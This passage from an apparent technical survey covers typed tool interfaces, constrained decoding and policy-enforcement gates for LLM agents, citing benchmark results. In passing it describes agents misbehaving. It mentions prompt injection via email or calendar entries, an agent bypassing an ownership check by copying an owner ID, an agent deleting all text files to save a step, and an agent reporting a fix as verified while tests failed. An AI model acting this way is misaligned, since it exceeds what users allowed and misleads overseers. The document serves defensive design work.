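Odersky and colleagues attribute the improvement to structured results and the compiler's error messages. That may be right for the airline tasks, but the largest gain was in retail, where the model's tool description, printed in the paper's appendix, gives every function's return type as a plain `String`. The Scala agents could also combine several calls in one program, which the others couldn't, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

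The close match with the schemas kept the work small. The reusable library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each customer-service domain took a few hundred more. Stronger types would take longer to write, but Scala could express some of them directly:

```scala
def refund(order: OwnedOrder)
          (to: order.Destination, cents: Int): Receipt
```

Here `order.Destination` is a type that belongs to one particular order, so the compiler would reject a program that looked up two orders and sent the refund for one to the card used for the other. This covers part of condition 5. Noonan's invisible names serve the same purpose in Haskell.

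*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) gives a formal type system for the configuration files that describe an agent's tools and loops, not for programs that the model writes. It can detect a loop that has no way to finish, but it treats every tool as a function from strings to strings.

Odersky and colleagues list correctness, or whether the agent does the right thing, among their non-goals: "We do not target hallucination or logical errors by the model." Zhao and colleagues state the same limit: "Well-typed is not correct."

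### Four bugs that λ-Tool excludes

Sarthak Shah's *λ-Tool* (2026) addresses programs that crash or run forever. It is a small language for models to write instead of Python when combining tool calls. It has few features because each extra one gives the model another way to make a mistake.

| Bug | Rule that excludes it |
|---|---|
| A failed tool call crashes the program | The program must say what to do if the call succeeds and if it fails |
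| The program reads a field that isn't in the result | The type of each result lists its fields |
| The program repeats a write by accident | A program must use a value of a *linear* type exactly once |
| The program never ends | There is no recursion or `while`, only steps that go through a finished list |

Each tool also declares whether it reads, writes or uses the network. A program can apply a pure function to a list with `map`, but it must use a separate operation, `traverse`, if the function calls a tool. `traverse` stops at the first error, and any refunds the program made before the error would remain in place.

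The protection against repeated writes applies only to values that the developer has declared linear. The email tool in Shah's example takes an ordinary record, and nothing in the documented rules stops a program from calling it twice with the same message. A refund tool declared the same way could issue the same refund twice.

The language also avoids some crashes by continuing with a doubtful number, such as 0 when a program divides by zero. If a program splits a refund over the returned items and the list of items is empty, the amount is 0, where most languages would report an error. The type `Int` allows 0, as it allows −5,000, so the program still makes the call. Shah ran 178 tests on the type checker, some of which generate a total of 200,000 random programs. The tests are evidence that the checker follows its rules, but they don't measure whether agents finish more tasks.

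### Plans checked against conditions

*Guardians of the Agents* (2025), by Erik Meijer, who worked on programming languages at Microsoft and Meta, proposes a design that addresses correctness. The agent writes a complete plan in JSON, with variables standing for results that don't exist yet. A verifier checks the plan against formal rules, and the harness runs the plan only if it passes.

Since the model writes the plan before any tool runs, text in an email can't add a step to it. The model could still write a harmful step because of a misleading tool description or a malicious user. One of Meijer's rules therefore bars inbox data from reaching the body of an email to anyone outside the company. A static analysis tool can search the plan for a data flow that breaks this rule.

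Meijer's other example concerns an agent that should delete the files `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The tool `delete_file` takes a pattern, and the agent saves a step by deleting `*.txt`, which removes every text file in the folder. Write F for the files before the plan runs and F′ for the files afterward. The obvious condition on the task is

foo.txt ∉ F′ ∧ bar.txt ∉ F′

The plan satisfies it, because both files are gone. What is missing is a *frame condition*, which states what must stay the same. Meijer adds one to the tool, so that files which don't match the pattern remain, and writes that the plan then fails. But the plan would still pass, since deleting all text files does make the task's condition true. The task needs a frame condition of its own:

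∀f ∉ {foo.txt, bar.txt}: f ∈ F′ ⇔ f ∈ F

The verifier now has to prove that no other file disappears, which it can't do for `*.txt`. The correct plan deletes the two files by name, and the tool's frame condition lets the verifier prove that the rest are untouched.

Refund conditions need the same care, because one that requires only that the customer receive 5,000 cents for one order would accept a plan that also refunds the customer's other orders. Each new request needs its own condition, and a model that translates the customer's words into logic can get that condition wrong.

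Some checks, such as those on the amount left on an order, have to wait until the plan runs. Meijer compares them to array accesses in Java, where the compiler checks the types and the running program checks that the index is in range. Meijer also wrote that nobody had formally measured how planning ahead affects an agent's success. The results for TACIT and LACUNA fill part of that gap, but their agents could look at one result before writing the next program. Planning a whole customer conversation in advance would be harder.

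In the 2025 article, Meijer also wanted the agent to prove that its plan is safe before acting, but the examples contain no such proof and leave the checking to separate tools. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a write-up of a talk Meijer gave that year, illustrates the idea in Lean with plans that can read files, delete files or finish. Two rules define a property called `NoDeletion`. A plan that finishes immediately has the property, and a plan that reads a file has it if the rest of the plan has it whatever the file contains. No rule covers deletion, so no proof exists for a plan that deletes a file. The harness accepts a plan only with a proof that Lean has checked, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

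A shop could define a property `VerifiedFirst` in the same way. A plan that asks for the customer's code branches on whether the code is correct, and the property would allow payments only in the correct-code branch. The proof would cover every code a customer might type, but it would still depend on the interpreter, the software that carries out the plan. As AI Engineer points out, an interpreter that secretly deletes files whenever a plan reads one would make the proof of `NoDeletion` worthless.

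## Whether stricter interfaces make models more accurate

A checker that rejects a harmful plan prevents the harm, but the model still has to write a good plan. A stricter interface might also lead the model to choose better calls. In the refund example, the checker blocks a payment of 6,000 cents on an order with 5,000 left, but we would need separate evidence that a stricter interface makes the model propose 5,000 more often.

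In a small pilot for *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) measured the two effects separately. They described the same debugging tools to an agent in plain English, in JSON Schema, and in JSON Schema with detailed error messages, always with the same information. With schemas, the agent made fewer malformed calls but no fewer valid calls that didn't help with the task. The agent's model had only 0.5 billion parameters and solved none of the tasks in any version, so the pilot can't show whether a schema would improve a capable model's choices. TACIT's small gains on tau2-bench don't settle the question either, because its Scala functions took plain strings.

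### Code that can still type-check

Strict decoding keeps a model's output within a grammar. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, extended the idea to types. An ordinary type checker can't do this job because it judges complete programs, and a half-written program usually fails. The decoder needs to determine whether the text so far can still become a well-typed program. If L is the set of well-typed programs, the set of acceptable beginnings is

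Lᵖ = { s | some continuation s′ makes ss′ a program in L }

The decoder starts with a text s in Lᵖ and repeats three steps:

1. The model proposes a token t.
2. If s followed by t is in Lᵖ, the decoder adds t to the text.
3. If not, the decoder sets the probability of t to zero and draws another token.

For the second step, which is the hard one, Mündler and colleagues built a *prefix automaton*, a machine that reads the program character by character. Its state records which part of the program it is reading, which variables exist and what type the current expression must have. The automaton enters a state only if some continuation from there leads to a complete, well-typed program. If a token contains a character that leaves the automaton with no state to enter, the decoder rejects that token.

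In one example, a TypeScript program has a number called `num`, and CodeLlama 34B has just written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` needs a string. Without constraints, the model continued with `, 10)`, and the program didn't compile. With constraints, the automaton searches for a way to get from a number to a string by reading fields, calling functions or applying operators. It finds that `num.toString()` produces a string, so it permits `.toString()` and forbids the comma. The model then completed the program correctly.

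In principle, the same method could stop a model from passing an order number to a function that requires an `OwnedOrder`. The search would find no way to turn the string into an order, so the decoder would reject the opening quotation mark. But the 2025 implementation can't do this yet because it doesn't support types that programmers define.

### More programs compile than work

Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. Without constraints, 94 percent of the compilation errors were type errors and 6 percent were syntax errors, so a grammar alone would have prevented few of them. When the models wrote programs from descriptions, type constraints reduced compilation errors by 74.8 percent on HumanEval and 56.0 percent on MBPP. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by an average of only 3.5 percent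 in relative terms.

The table gives the HumanEval results. Each model wrote 636 programs, four for each of 159 exercises.

| Model | Failed to compile, unconstrained | Failed to compile, with types | Passed tests, unconstrained | Passed tests, with types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 44 | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 13 | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 2 | 69.5% | 71.2% |
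| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 26 | 5 | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 28 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 2 | 79.6% | 81.8% |

Without constraints, about 130 of Qwen's programs failed their tests. Only 17 of those failed to compile, so even perfect type constraints could have fixed at most 17. The other failing programs were well-typed but did the wrong thing.

Getting programs to compile also helped some models much more than others. With constraints, 21 more of Qwen's programs compiled across both collections, and 15 of them were correct. For Gemma 2 2B, the published figures imply that about 15 of the 99 additional programs were correct. Qwen, the stronger model, often had the right solution apart from a type error, while Gemma's programs were usually wrong in other ways too.

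Constraints helped most when the models had to repair programs that didn't compile, raising the pass rate by an average of 37 percent of its starting value. That test favored constraints because they prevent compilation errors.

Types have a similar limit with human programmers. In *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), Gao, Bird and Barr studied 400 bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects. They added type annotations to the code from just before each fix and ran two type checkers, Microsoft's TypeScript and Facebook's Flow. Each checker detected 60 bugs, or 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11.5 to 18.5 percent. Of the bugs that neither detected, 78 percent were errors in implementing the specification. The next largest group was strings with the wrong content, such as a bad web address, which these checkers do not distinguish from correct strings.

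The 15 percent probably understates the benefit of types, because these bugs had already reached a public repository, usually after testing and review. A programmer who uses types would catch many others before sharing the code. The study also contains some direct evidence for richer types. Of the 60 bugs that TypeScript detected, it caught 22 only because version 2.0 had added a strict check for missing values.

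Types can prevent particular bugs, but typed projects don't necessarily have fewer bugs overall. A later paper, also called *To Type or Not to Type*, compared projects on GitHub and found that bug fixes made up 20.6 percent of commits in TypeScript projects and 12.6 percent in JavaScript projects. This doesn't show that TypeScript causes bugs, because the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully the developers recorded bugs.

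### When constraints make code worse

Mündler and colleagues applied constraints only where the first attempt had failed to compile, because their software covers only part of TypeScript. Those attempts already counted as failures, so the constraints could not lower the score.

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) used the same six models and applied the same software to every program. Unconstrained models did significantly better in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the other two showed no significant difference. At the least random setting, Qwen2.5 32B passed 82.3 percent of the HumanEval exercises without constraints and 72.3 percent with them. For Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 35.7 and 32.0 percent. Even the share of Qwen's programs that compiled fell, from 98.1 to 90.9 percent, partly because some constrained programs hit the time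 or length limit.

Biagiola and colleagues attribute this to *misalignment*, a term that has nothing to do with human values here. They compare three sets of programs: M, those the model is likely to write; C, those the constraint accepts; and T, those the target language accepts. They define alignment as the share of all these programs that belong to all three sets:

alignment = |M ∩ C ∩ T| / |M ∪ C ∪ T|

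A constraint is *unsound* if it accepts programs outside T and *incomplete* if it rejects programs inside T. The TypeScript constraint was incomplete. Without constraints, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 HumanEval solutions that compiled, and the constraint would have rejected 982 of them.

One exercise asks for the number of even and odd palindromes up to n. The model's natural solution calls a function `isPalindrome` and defines it further down, which TypeScript allows. The constraint doesn't support calls to functions defined later, so it blocks the name after `is`. The model completes the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is "not a number". It then writes a helper function that nothing calls. The program is well typed but gives the wrong answer.

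If the model gives nearly all its probability to a token that the constraint forbids, the decoder has to choose a continuation to which the model gave low probability. Sometimes the model then repeats itself until it runs out of time.

To test how much completeness matters, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple configuration file format whose whole grammar a constraint can cover. The table gives the share of files that exactly matched the expected answer.

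| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | Same grammar, no space allowed before `=` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model a great deal but did not help the largest. Forbidding one optional space, which has no effect on the meaning of a TOML file, reduced the largest model's correct answers by 97 percent, mostly because the model ran out of time. Forbidding comments did no harm.

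Training can reduce the problem. After Biagiola and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 32B for programs that the TypeScript constraint accepts, its constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3 to 77.6 percent. The trained model still scored higher without the constraint, at 82.0 percent.

A refund tool can have the same problem. Suppose its `amount` is a string of digits, in cents, and the model is about to write "50.00" for a fifty-dollar refund. A validator would reject the decimal point and return an error, and the model could try again with "5000". Under strict decoding, the model can't write the decimal point after "50". It can only add another digit or close the quotation marks, and if it closes them, the customer gets fifty cents. Naming the field `amount_cents` would make the mistake less likely, because the model reads the name before it writes the number.

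Other research disagrees about how much harm the constraint itself causes. *The Format Tax* (2026) attributes most of the accuracy loss to requesting a particular format in the prompt, and finds little further difference when the decoder enforces that format. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives a proof that constraints do no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Both results are compatible with the TOML experiment, where no model did worse with the complete grammar.

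Models may also need room to reason. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that a small model doing arithmetic inside a rigid schema may produce a valid object with the wrong answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) found that larger and newer models lose less accuracy under constraints, but still do better if they reason freely first. A refund agent, for example, can work out the amount in ordinary text before it starts the call.

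### The same actions through different tools

Experiments on code and configuration files are only indirect evidence about tools. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested tool interfaces directly in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*. They wrote 2,748 requests for simulated devices and services, such as thermostats, calendars and robot vacuums, and offered the actions through up to 32 sets of tools. Software translated every call back into the original action. Since every interface allowed the same actions, any difference in success had to come from how the model handled the interface.

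The original thermostat tool takes a zone, a mode and a temperature. In one variant, the agent can't name the zone directly. It first calls a resolver with a phrase such as "upstairs" and gets back a handle, which it passes to the thermostat tool. The resolver is in effect a smart constructor, since only it can create a valid handle. Another variant splits the action into five calls: one opens a transaction, three set the zone, mode and temperature, and the last commits the change. This resembles typestate, because each call is legal only after certain others.

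Liu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train one model, Qwen3-4B, on a mixture of seven interfaces. The table shows its success rate before and after training.

| Interface | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 77% | 81% |
| Separate tools for low and high numbers | 76% | 81% |
| Handle from a resolver | 77% | 88% |
| Five-step transaction | 28% | 62% |
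| All tools in a domain merged into one | 36% | 79% |

Before training, the resolver made no difference to this model. Other models that managed the extra call did as well as with the original tools or slightly better. After training, this model did better with handles than with the original tools, but the resolver accepts free text, so it may have done part of the matching for the model. Narrower arguments didn't help the untrained model either. In the second row, one thermostat tool accepts only temperatures below 20 and another only those of 20 or more, much as a refinement type would.

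Adding the transaction sharply reduced accuracy. Typical errors were writing to a transaction the model had never opened and failing to commit. Qwen3-4B followed the steps correctly 97 percent of the time when given simple, isolated instructions, so it could follow the protocol but did so less reliably in longer requests. Most of the older models had similar problems, though Qwen2.5 32B scored 77 percent, about the same as with the original tools. The two newer Qwen3.5 models also performed well.

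This problem arises when a developer turns each state change into a separate tool. The developer can avoid it by keeping the states inside the harness. For example, the Rust type `Session<Verified>` adds no steps for the model, which still makes a single refund call.

### Errors of form and errors of choice

A failed call may contain the right decision in the wrong format. To measure how often this happened, Liu and colleagues rescored the models, this time executing malformed calls whenever the software could identify the original action they stood for.

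The merged interface, where a single tool called `execute` takes the name of the operation as an argument, had the largest effect. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 77 percent with the original tools and 7 percent with the merged one. Executing its malformed calls recovered 69 of the 70 lost points, so the model had almost always chosen the right action but had often written it as a call to a tool that no longer existed under that name. For Qwen3-4B, the same method recovered 38 of the 41 lost points.

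Strict decoding fixes errors of this kind. When Liu and colleagues forced the first call to fit the schema, Qwen3-30B-A3B's score rose from 7 to 74 percent. But with the transaction, the same constraint lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 11 points. A grammar can force the model to use an available tool, but it doesn't ensure that the model commits the transaction afterward.

Newer models make far fewer malformed calls. Executing malformed calls anyway never raised the scores of the two Qwen3.5 models by more than 2 points. But their scores fell from more than 80 percent to between 20 and 25 percent when the merged tool put all its arguments inside a nested object. The scores of two commercial models from 2026, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, each varied by 32 points between equivalent interfaces. Both models had more trouble with a long list of tools than with calls that depend on each other.

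Liu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on existing benchmarks. In tau2-bench, the transaction lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 10 points on both the airline and retail tasks, although the airline drop could be chance because there are only 50 airline tasks. They did not test the resolver there, so its effect on a customer-service agent is still unknown.

They did isolate three other features of tau2-bench's tools, using Qwen3-4B and 160 tasks for each:

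- Moving a policy rule from the prompt to the description of the tool it governs had no effect.
- Listing only the state changes that were currently legal raised success by 8.8 points.
- Replacing one lookup with a chain of three lowered success by 86.1 points.

The second result supports Concordat's practice of hiding tools until the model may use them, at least for a small model. The third is a reason for caution about giving each piece of evidence its own tool. If a refund needs a customer, an order and a balance, the harness can look up all three in one call and return a single handle. The types inside the harness can stay just as strict, and the model has only one result to carry forward.

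## How much of a written policy can be encoded

A harness can enforce only rules that someone has expressed in code, and companies write most of their rules in English. An airline's policy may contain the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" and also an instruction not to offer compensation unless the customer asks for it. A programmer can write code that checks the first rule against the booking, but applying the second requires deciding what counts as asking.

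*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) examines three agent policies to determine how many of their rules ordinary code could enforce.

### Sorting policies rule by rule

The Carnegie Mellon University team began with 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Forty-nine had no safety rules for the agent, and 19 had only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven had requirements precise enough to check against a record of the agent's actions. From those seven, the team chose tau2-bench's airline policy and CAR-bench, which simulates a voice assistant in a car.

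The third domain came from MedAgentBench, a benchmark for medical-records assistants that has no safety policy. A language model wrote 50 rules from a description of the assistant and its tools, and an automated hazard analysis supplied another 38.

Hong and colleagues treated each sentence of the two existing policies as a possible requirement. They set aside sentences that only gave information, such as what a customer's profile contains, and rules that an agent's behavior couldn't fulfill. They then decided whether any of six mechanisms could enforce each remaining rule. The last column of the table below adds the closest technique from type systems.

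| Mechanism | Example for an airline agent | Closest technique |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Check that the ticket belongs to the customer before canceling it | smart constructor or refinement type |
| Schema constraint | Reject output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer | JSON Schema itself |
| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until authentication succeeds | typestate |
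| Information flow | Keep other passengers' data from reaching the agent | TACIT's `Classified` wrapper |
| User confirmation | Have fixed code, not the model, ask the customer to confirm | typestate |
| Response template | Show a fixed summary after a cancellation | none needed |

The six mechanisms could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74 percent.

| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable | Enforceable by API validation alone |
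|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 51 | 42 | 34 |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 16 |

Of the 93 enforceable rules, 88 (95 percent) needed only validation, schemas, confirmations or templates. The other five, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking.

"Enforceable" here means a check could exist, even if nobody on the team could write it. Ten of the medical rules required expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Without those ten, the enforceable share falls to 66 percent. The medical policy is also a weak guide to what hospitals would require, since software generated it.

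Few of the rules concern the order of events, but a single one can govern nearly every tool, so its share of an agent's errors may be much larger than its share of the policy. For example, tau2-bench's retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of every conversation, although the airline domain has no tool for this, as Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) point out in *NOMOS*. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, encoded the retail, airline and telecom policies as 45 rules in Lean and checked every tool call against them. Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped, 411 came too early, mostly before the agent had authenticated the customer or looked up the record. Two rules stricter than the benchmark's policy account for 164 of these, but the other 247 make up 15 percent of all the stopped calls.

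### Violations and completed tasks

Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without enforcement of the checks. The prompt contained the full policy in both cases. Without enforcement, software recorded violations but let the calls through.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
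| tau2-bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The checks eliminated violations of the encoded rules by design. The gains in completed tasks are more informative, because critics often expect guardrails to hinder agents. These gains were statistically significant on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench, but those on the 50 airline tasks could be due to chance. Both models are now old, and the drop from 52 to 20 percent between them suggests that current models break fewer rules. But GPT-5 still broke a rule in 62 percent of tasks when simulated users tried to manipulate the medical agent.

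Hong and colleagues think the checks helped because a blocked call returns an error message that explains the problem, so the agent can try something else. LeanGuard's results give this some support. Task success fell from 72.7 percent without the guard to 68.9 percent when it refused calls without an explanation. When it also named the violated rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9 percent, not significantly below the unguarded figure. But the difference between the two kinds of refusal could be due to chance.

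The ownership check in the Carnegie Mellon experiment can be bypassed. The team added a `user_id` argument to `cancel_ticket` and compared it with the ticket's owner, but the model fills in that argument. An agent that had looked up a stranger's ticket could copy the owner's ID into the call and pass the check. The harness should take the ID from the session instead, as in the refund example.

### What the code could not enforce

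The requirements that Hong and colleagues judged unenforceable fell into four groups:

- **Tone and style.** A medical assistant should stay neutral.
- **Invented information.** The agent should say nothing that neither the user nor a tool has provided.
- **Conversational procedure.** When booking a flight, the agent should ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- **Common sense.** The agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks.

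More of a policy can be encoded if the company is willing to change its rules. A harness could enforce the booking procedure by splitting the conversation into stages, each with its own agent. It could enforce the compensation rule by blocking the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Hong and colleagues give this version of the compensation rule as an example of a weaker but more precise rule. It would block compensation for a customer who wrote "I want something for the delay", so the guarantee would cover a different rule from the one the company intended.

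### Three rules as types

tau2-bench forbids agents to cancel a booking once the passenger has flown any part of it. This suits a smart constructor. A function `findUnflownBooking` looks up the flights and returns an `UnflownBooking` only if none has departed, and `cancel` accepts nothing else. As with the refund balance, the database has to repeat the comparison as it records the cancellation.

The rule about basic economy suits a refinement type, but it is harder to encode than it looks. In Yu and colleagues' study, a language model turned the sentence into a rule that blocks the tool `update_reservation_flights` for every basic economy booking. Yu and colleagues note that the rule reaches further than the sentence. Elsewhere, the airline's policy lets these passengers change cabin if they keep their flights, and agents use the same tool for that. For a reservation r, the list of new flights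 should therefore have the type

{new : [Flight] | cabin(r) = basic economy ⇒ new = flights(r)}

An upgrade with the same flights satisfies the condition, and a switch to a later flight does not.

CAR-bench marks some tools as requiring confirmation. Before calling one, the assistant must list the details of the action and get the user's explicit agreement. With typestate, the harness can store the proposed action in a `Confirmed` state and execute only that action, as `Session<Confirmed>` does with the order and amount. But users in a car agree by speaking, so something has to decide whether a reply like "sure, why not" is explicit agreement before the session can change state.

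### What types add to plain checks

If an `if` statement can enforce most rules, a company could put one at the top of each tool function without changing the type system. This would fix many problems. Hong and colleagues observe, for example, that an agent in tau2-bench can cancel a flight that has already flown, because the rule against it is only in the prompt.

As with Metere's `dispatch` function, a type only prevents programmers from skipping the check. This protection matters more when several functions need the same fact. For example, a tool added later to cancel bookings for whole groups would need the same `UnflownBooking` evidence to call the function that changes the database.

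LeanGuard achieves something similar without types in the harness. Every call passes through one gate, which blocks any action that no rule permits, so a new tool without rules doesn't run. With such a gate, types mainly protect code that bypasses it, such as overnight batch jobs, the software that employees use, and programs that a model writes.

Neither Hong and colleagues nor Sankar and colleagues counted how often programmers skip a check, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Smart constructors take so little work that they seem worthwhile for any fact that several tools share. Refinements and typestate take more work and would be hard to justify for most of the 88 simple rules. They make more sense for payments, where a wrong comparison or a repeated call loses money.

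Types can also remove a choice that the model gets wrong. Sankar and colleagues built a search that takes a refused call and looks for a similar one that provably complies with the policy. It found a permitted alternative for 88 of 252 calls refused because of a bad argument. In 64 of those 88, it changed a refund's destination to the original payment method. The two-value `enum` for the destination would probably have prevented most of these errors.

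### Every payment is eventually confirmed

Some rules use only facts that code can evaluate, yet no harness can enforce them by approving or refusing calls. Suppose the accounts department must eventually confirm every refund. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analyzes this kind of rule. Let P be the set of action sequences in which every `pay` has a later `confirm`. The gate has to decide on the first `pay` before it knows what follows:

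1. If the gate blocks the payment, it may be interfering with a sequence that obeys the rule, since `confirm` might have come next.
2. If the gate allows the payment and `confirm` never comes, the sequence breaks the rule and the money is gone.

Waiting for more evidence doesn't help. After any finite number of actions, the confirmation could still arrive, so no finite record proves a violation.

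Ray's theorem generalizes the example. A *safety* rule is one that a sequence can break only at some definite point, after which nothing can repair it:

for every sequence x outside P, there is an n such that no continuation of x₁ … xₙ is in P.

Suppose at least one sequence of actions obeys a rule P, and a gate decides whether to allow each irreversible action before it happens, without ever interfering with a sequence that obeys P. The gate can enforce P if and only if P is a safety rule and the gate can compute, from the history and the predicates available to it, whether the next action would break P.

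The proof follows the payment example. If P is not a safety rule, some sequence x breaks it even though every beginning of x could be continued in a way that obeys P. The gate has to allow each action in x because such a continuation is still possible, so it allows all of x, which violates P.

Conditions 1 to 6 of the refund pass the first test, because a refund that breaks one of them does so at the moment of payment. For the confirmation rule, the shop has to compromise. It can hold each refund until the accounts department confirms it, which makes customers wait. Theorists call a monitor that can delay actions in this way an *edit automaton*, and Ray shows that it can enforce the payment rule. The shop can also forbid a second refund while the first is unconfirmed, which is a safety rule that limits unconfirmed refunds to one. With a deadline of, say, a day, the shop could detect a violation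 afterward, but the gate can't keep the deadline from passing.

Agent-C makes a similar substitution when it refuses to let an agent finish with a file still open.

The second test concerns predicates. Ray gives three policies for an assistant that sends emails and money. One caps the daily total for each recipient, another forbids all sending after the user revokes access, and the third forbids emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. Recorded data is enough to check the first two. For the third, something has to judge whether a text contains personal information, and the theorem assumes that this judgment is always correct.

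### Errors in the rules

A gate that works perfectly can also enforce the wrong rule. People write faulty specifications even for small, well-studied policies. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys and contradictions in the policy. Hong and colleagues used a corrected version of the benchmark.

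Language models make different mistakes. Yu and colleagues had a model with 26 billion parameters translate the tau2-bench policies into rules, then looked for rules that could not work. They found defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for retail. One retail rule, meant to ensure that customers were authenticated first, blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, so no conversation could continue. A much larger model similarly required authentication before any of the 14 airline tools, although the airline has no way to authenticate anyone.

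Simple name comparisons can find such defects. If T is the set of tools a rule blocks and E is the set of tools that can make the rule's condition true, NOMOS replaces T with T \ E, so a rule never blocks the tools that can satisfy its own condition. The check covers one rule at a time, so two rules can still block the tools that could satisfy each other's conditions.

Another error passed every check of this kind. A telecom policy requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that did the reverse, forbidding payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues detected the error by replaying old conversations in which an unguarded agent had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

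Replaying successful conversations reveals rules that block too much, but rules that block too little can go unnoticed until somebody exploits them, because they cause no trouble in ordinary conversations. In one of NOMOS's security tests, a rule weaker than the policy sentence it encoded let an attacker's calendar entry through. The rules Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Agent-C also blocked too little when they failed to tie customer data to the identified customer.

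A check can also pass because information is missing. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a compiler that produces checklists for a telecom agent. Without a special instruction, the compiler treated the step "enable roaming" as settled if the user was not traveling, and that condition looked satisfied when nobody had asked about travel. The fix was to tell the compiler that a condition nobody has discussed is not ruled out. A refund rule that blocks payment if the order is "already refunded" has the same weakness when the refund record fails to load. LeanGuard treats missing data as an error and refuses the call.

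The number of violations depends on the encoding, because the English wording of the confirmation rule leaves unclear whether changes can be confirmed in batches. Yu and colleagues found that 66.3 percent of an unguarded agent's changes to airline bookings broke the policy under a stricter reading, and 36.8 percent did under a reading that allows batch confirmation.

### Preconditions learned from use

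A company with thousands of tools may have no written rules for most of them. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, had language models infer a contract for each of 100 invented tools. Each contract lists the facts the tool requires, the facts it produces and its level of risk. The harness then used the contracts to show an agent only the tool it needed next.

From schemas and documentation, the models identified the facts each tool required almost perfectly, but they were less reliable about what each tool produced. For example, the documentation for a calendar search described its output as a list of events, while the next tool needed the identifier of one event. When Claude Opus 4.8 inferred the contracts from documentation, the harness showed the right tool at 84 percent of steps. When the model also had logs of earlier calls, the harness showed the right tool at all 283 steps. Agents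 completed 98 percent of the tasks with these contracts, 99 percent with handwritten ones and 77.5 percent when they saw every tool.

The logs came mostly from correct solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, so real logs would probably give worse results. The method also assumes a fixed vocabulary of facts, which someone has to define. A more basic problem is that a log of successful calls shows what a tool needs in order to run, and `refund` runs without an identity check, which only the shop's policy requires. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts, especially for tools that send, delete or share things.

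### Premises that a model judges

When code can't evaluate a predicate, a developer can have a language model judge it and leave the rest of the rule to code. *Think Before You Act* does this for each tool that changes data. A model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer asked for the change, and a fixed Boolean rule combines the answers. Code computes the dates, amounts and counts.

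Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, built proofs on top of such judgments. They describe an agent's work as a graph of steps, each with preconditions and postconditions, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish whatever a later step requires. The proof rests on an assumption called *LLMExec*. If the facts Π satisfy a step's precondition, then the model can produce new facts Π′ that satisfy its postcondition:

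Π ⊨ pre ⇒ there is a Π′ = LLM(step, Π) with Π′ ⊨ post

The proof assumes only that the model can succeed, so it shows that the plan is coherent, not that a particular run will work. After a run, Lean or Python checks the postconditions that code can evaluate, and a language model judges the others. In one run on a software bug, the agent treated its fix as verified while tests were still failing. The plan had been proved coherent, but the assumption was false for that step.

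Agents solved 58 percent of hard software tasks with plans that passed and 43 percent with plans that failed, although the comparison used only three plans of each kind. A language model wrote the conditions. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 of them by hand and found 36 errors, all of which made a condition too weak. Correcting these errors did not change any verdicts.

A proof with a judged premise is still a proof of an implication. If premises A₁ to Aₖ together imply that a refund is permitted, then

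Pr(refund not permitted) ≤ Pr(A₁ false) + … + Pr(Aₖ false)

If three premises are judged, and each is false in 2 percent of the approved cases, at most 6 percent of the approved refunds break the rule. The proof rules out every other source of error, as long as the remaining premises hold, but it can't lower the 6 percent limit.

Errors accumulate when an agent makes many attempts. If a judge misses a violation with probability β, and the misses are independent, the probability that at least one of H violations gets through is

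1 − (1 − β)^H

For β = 0.02 and H = 50, that is 64 percent.

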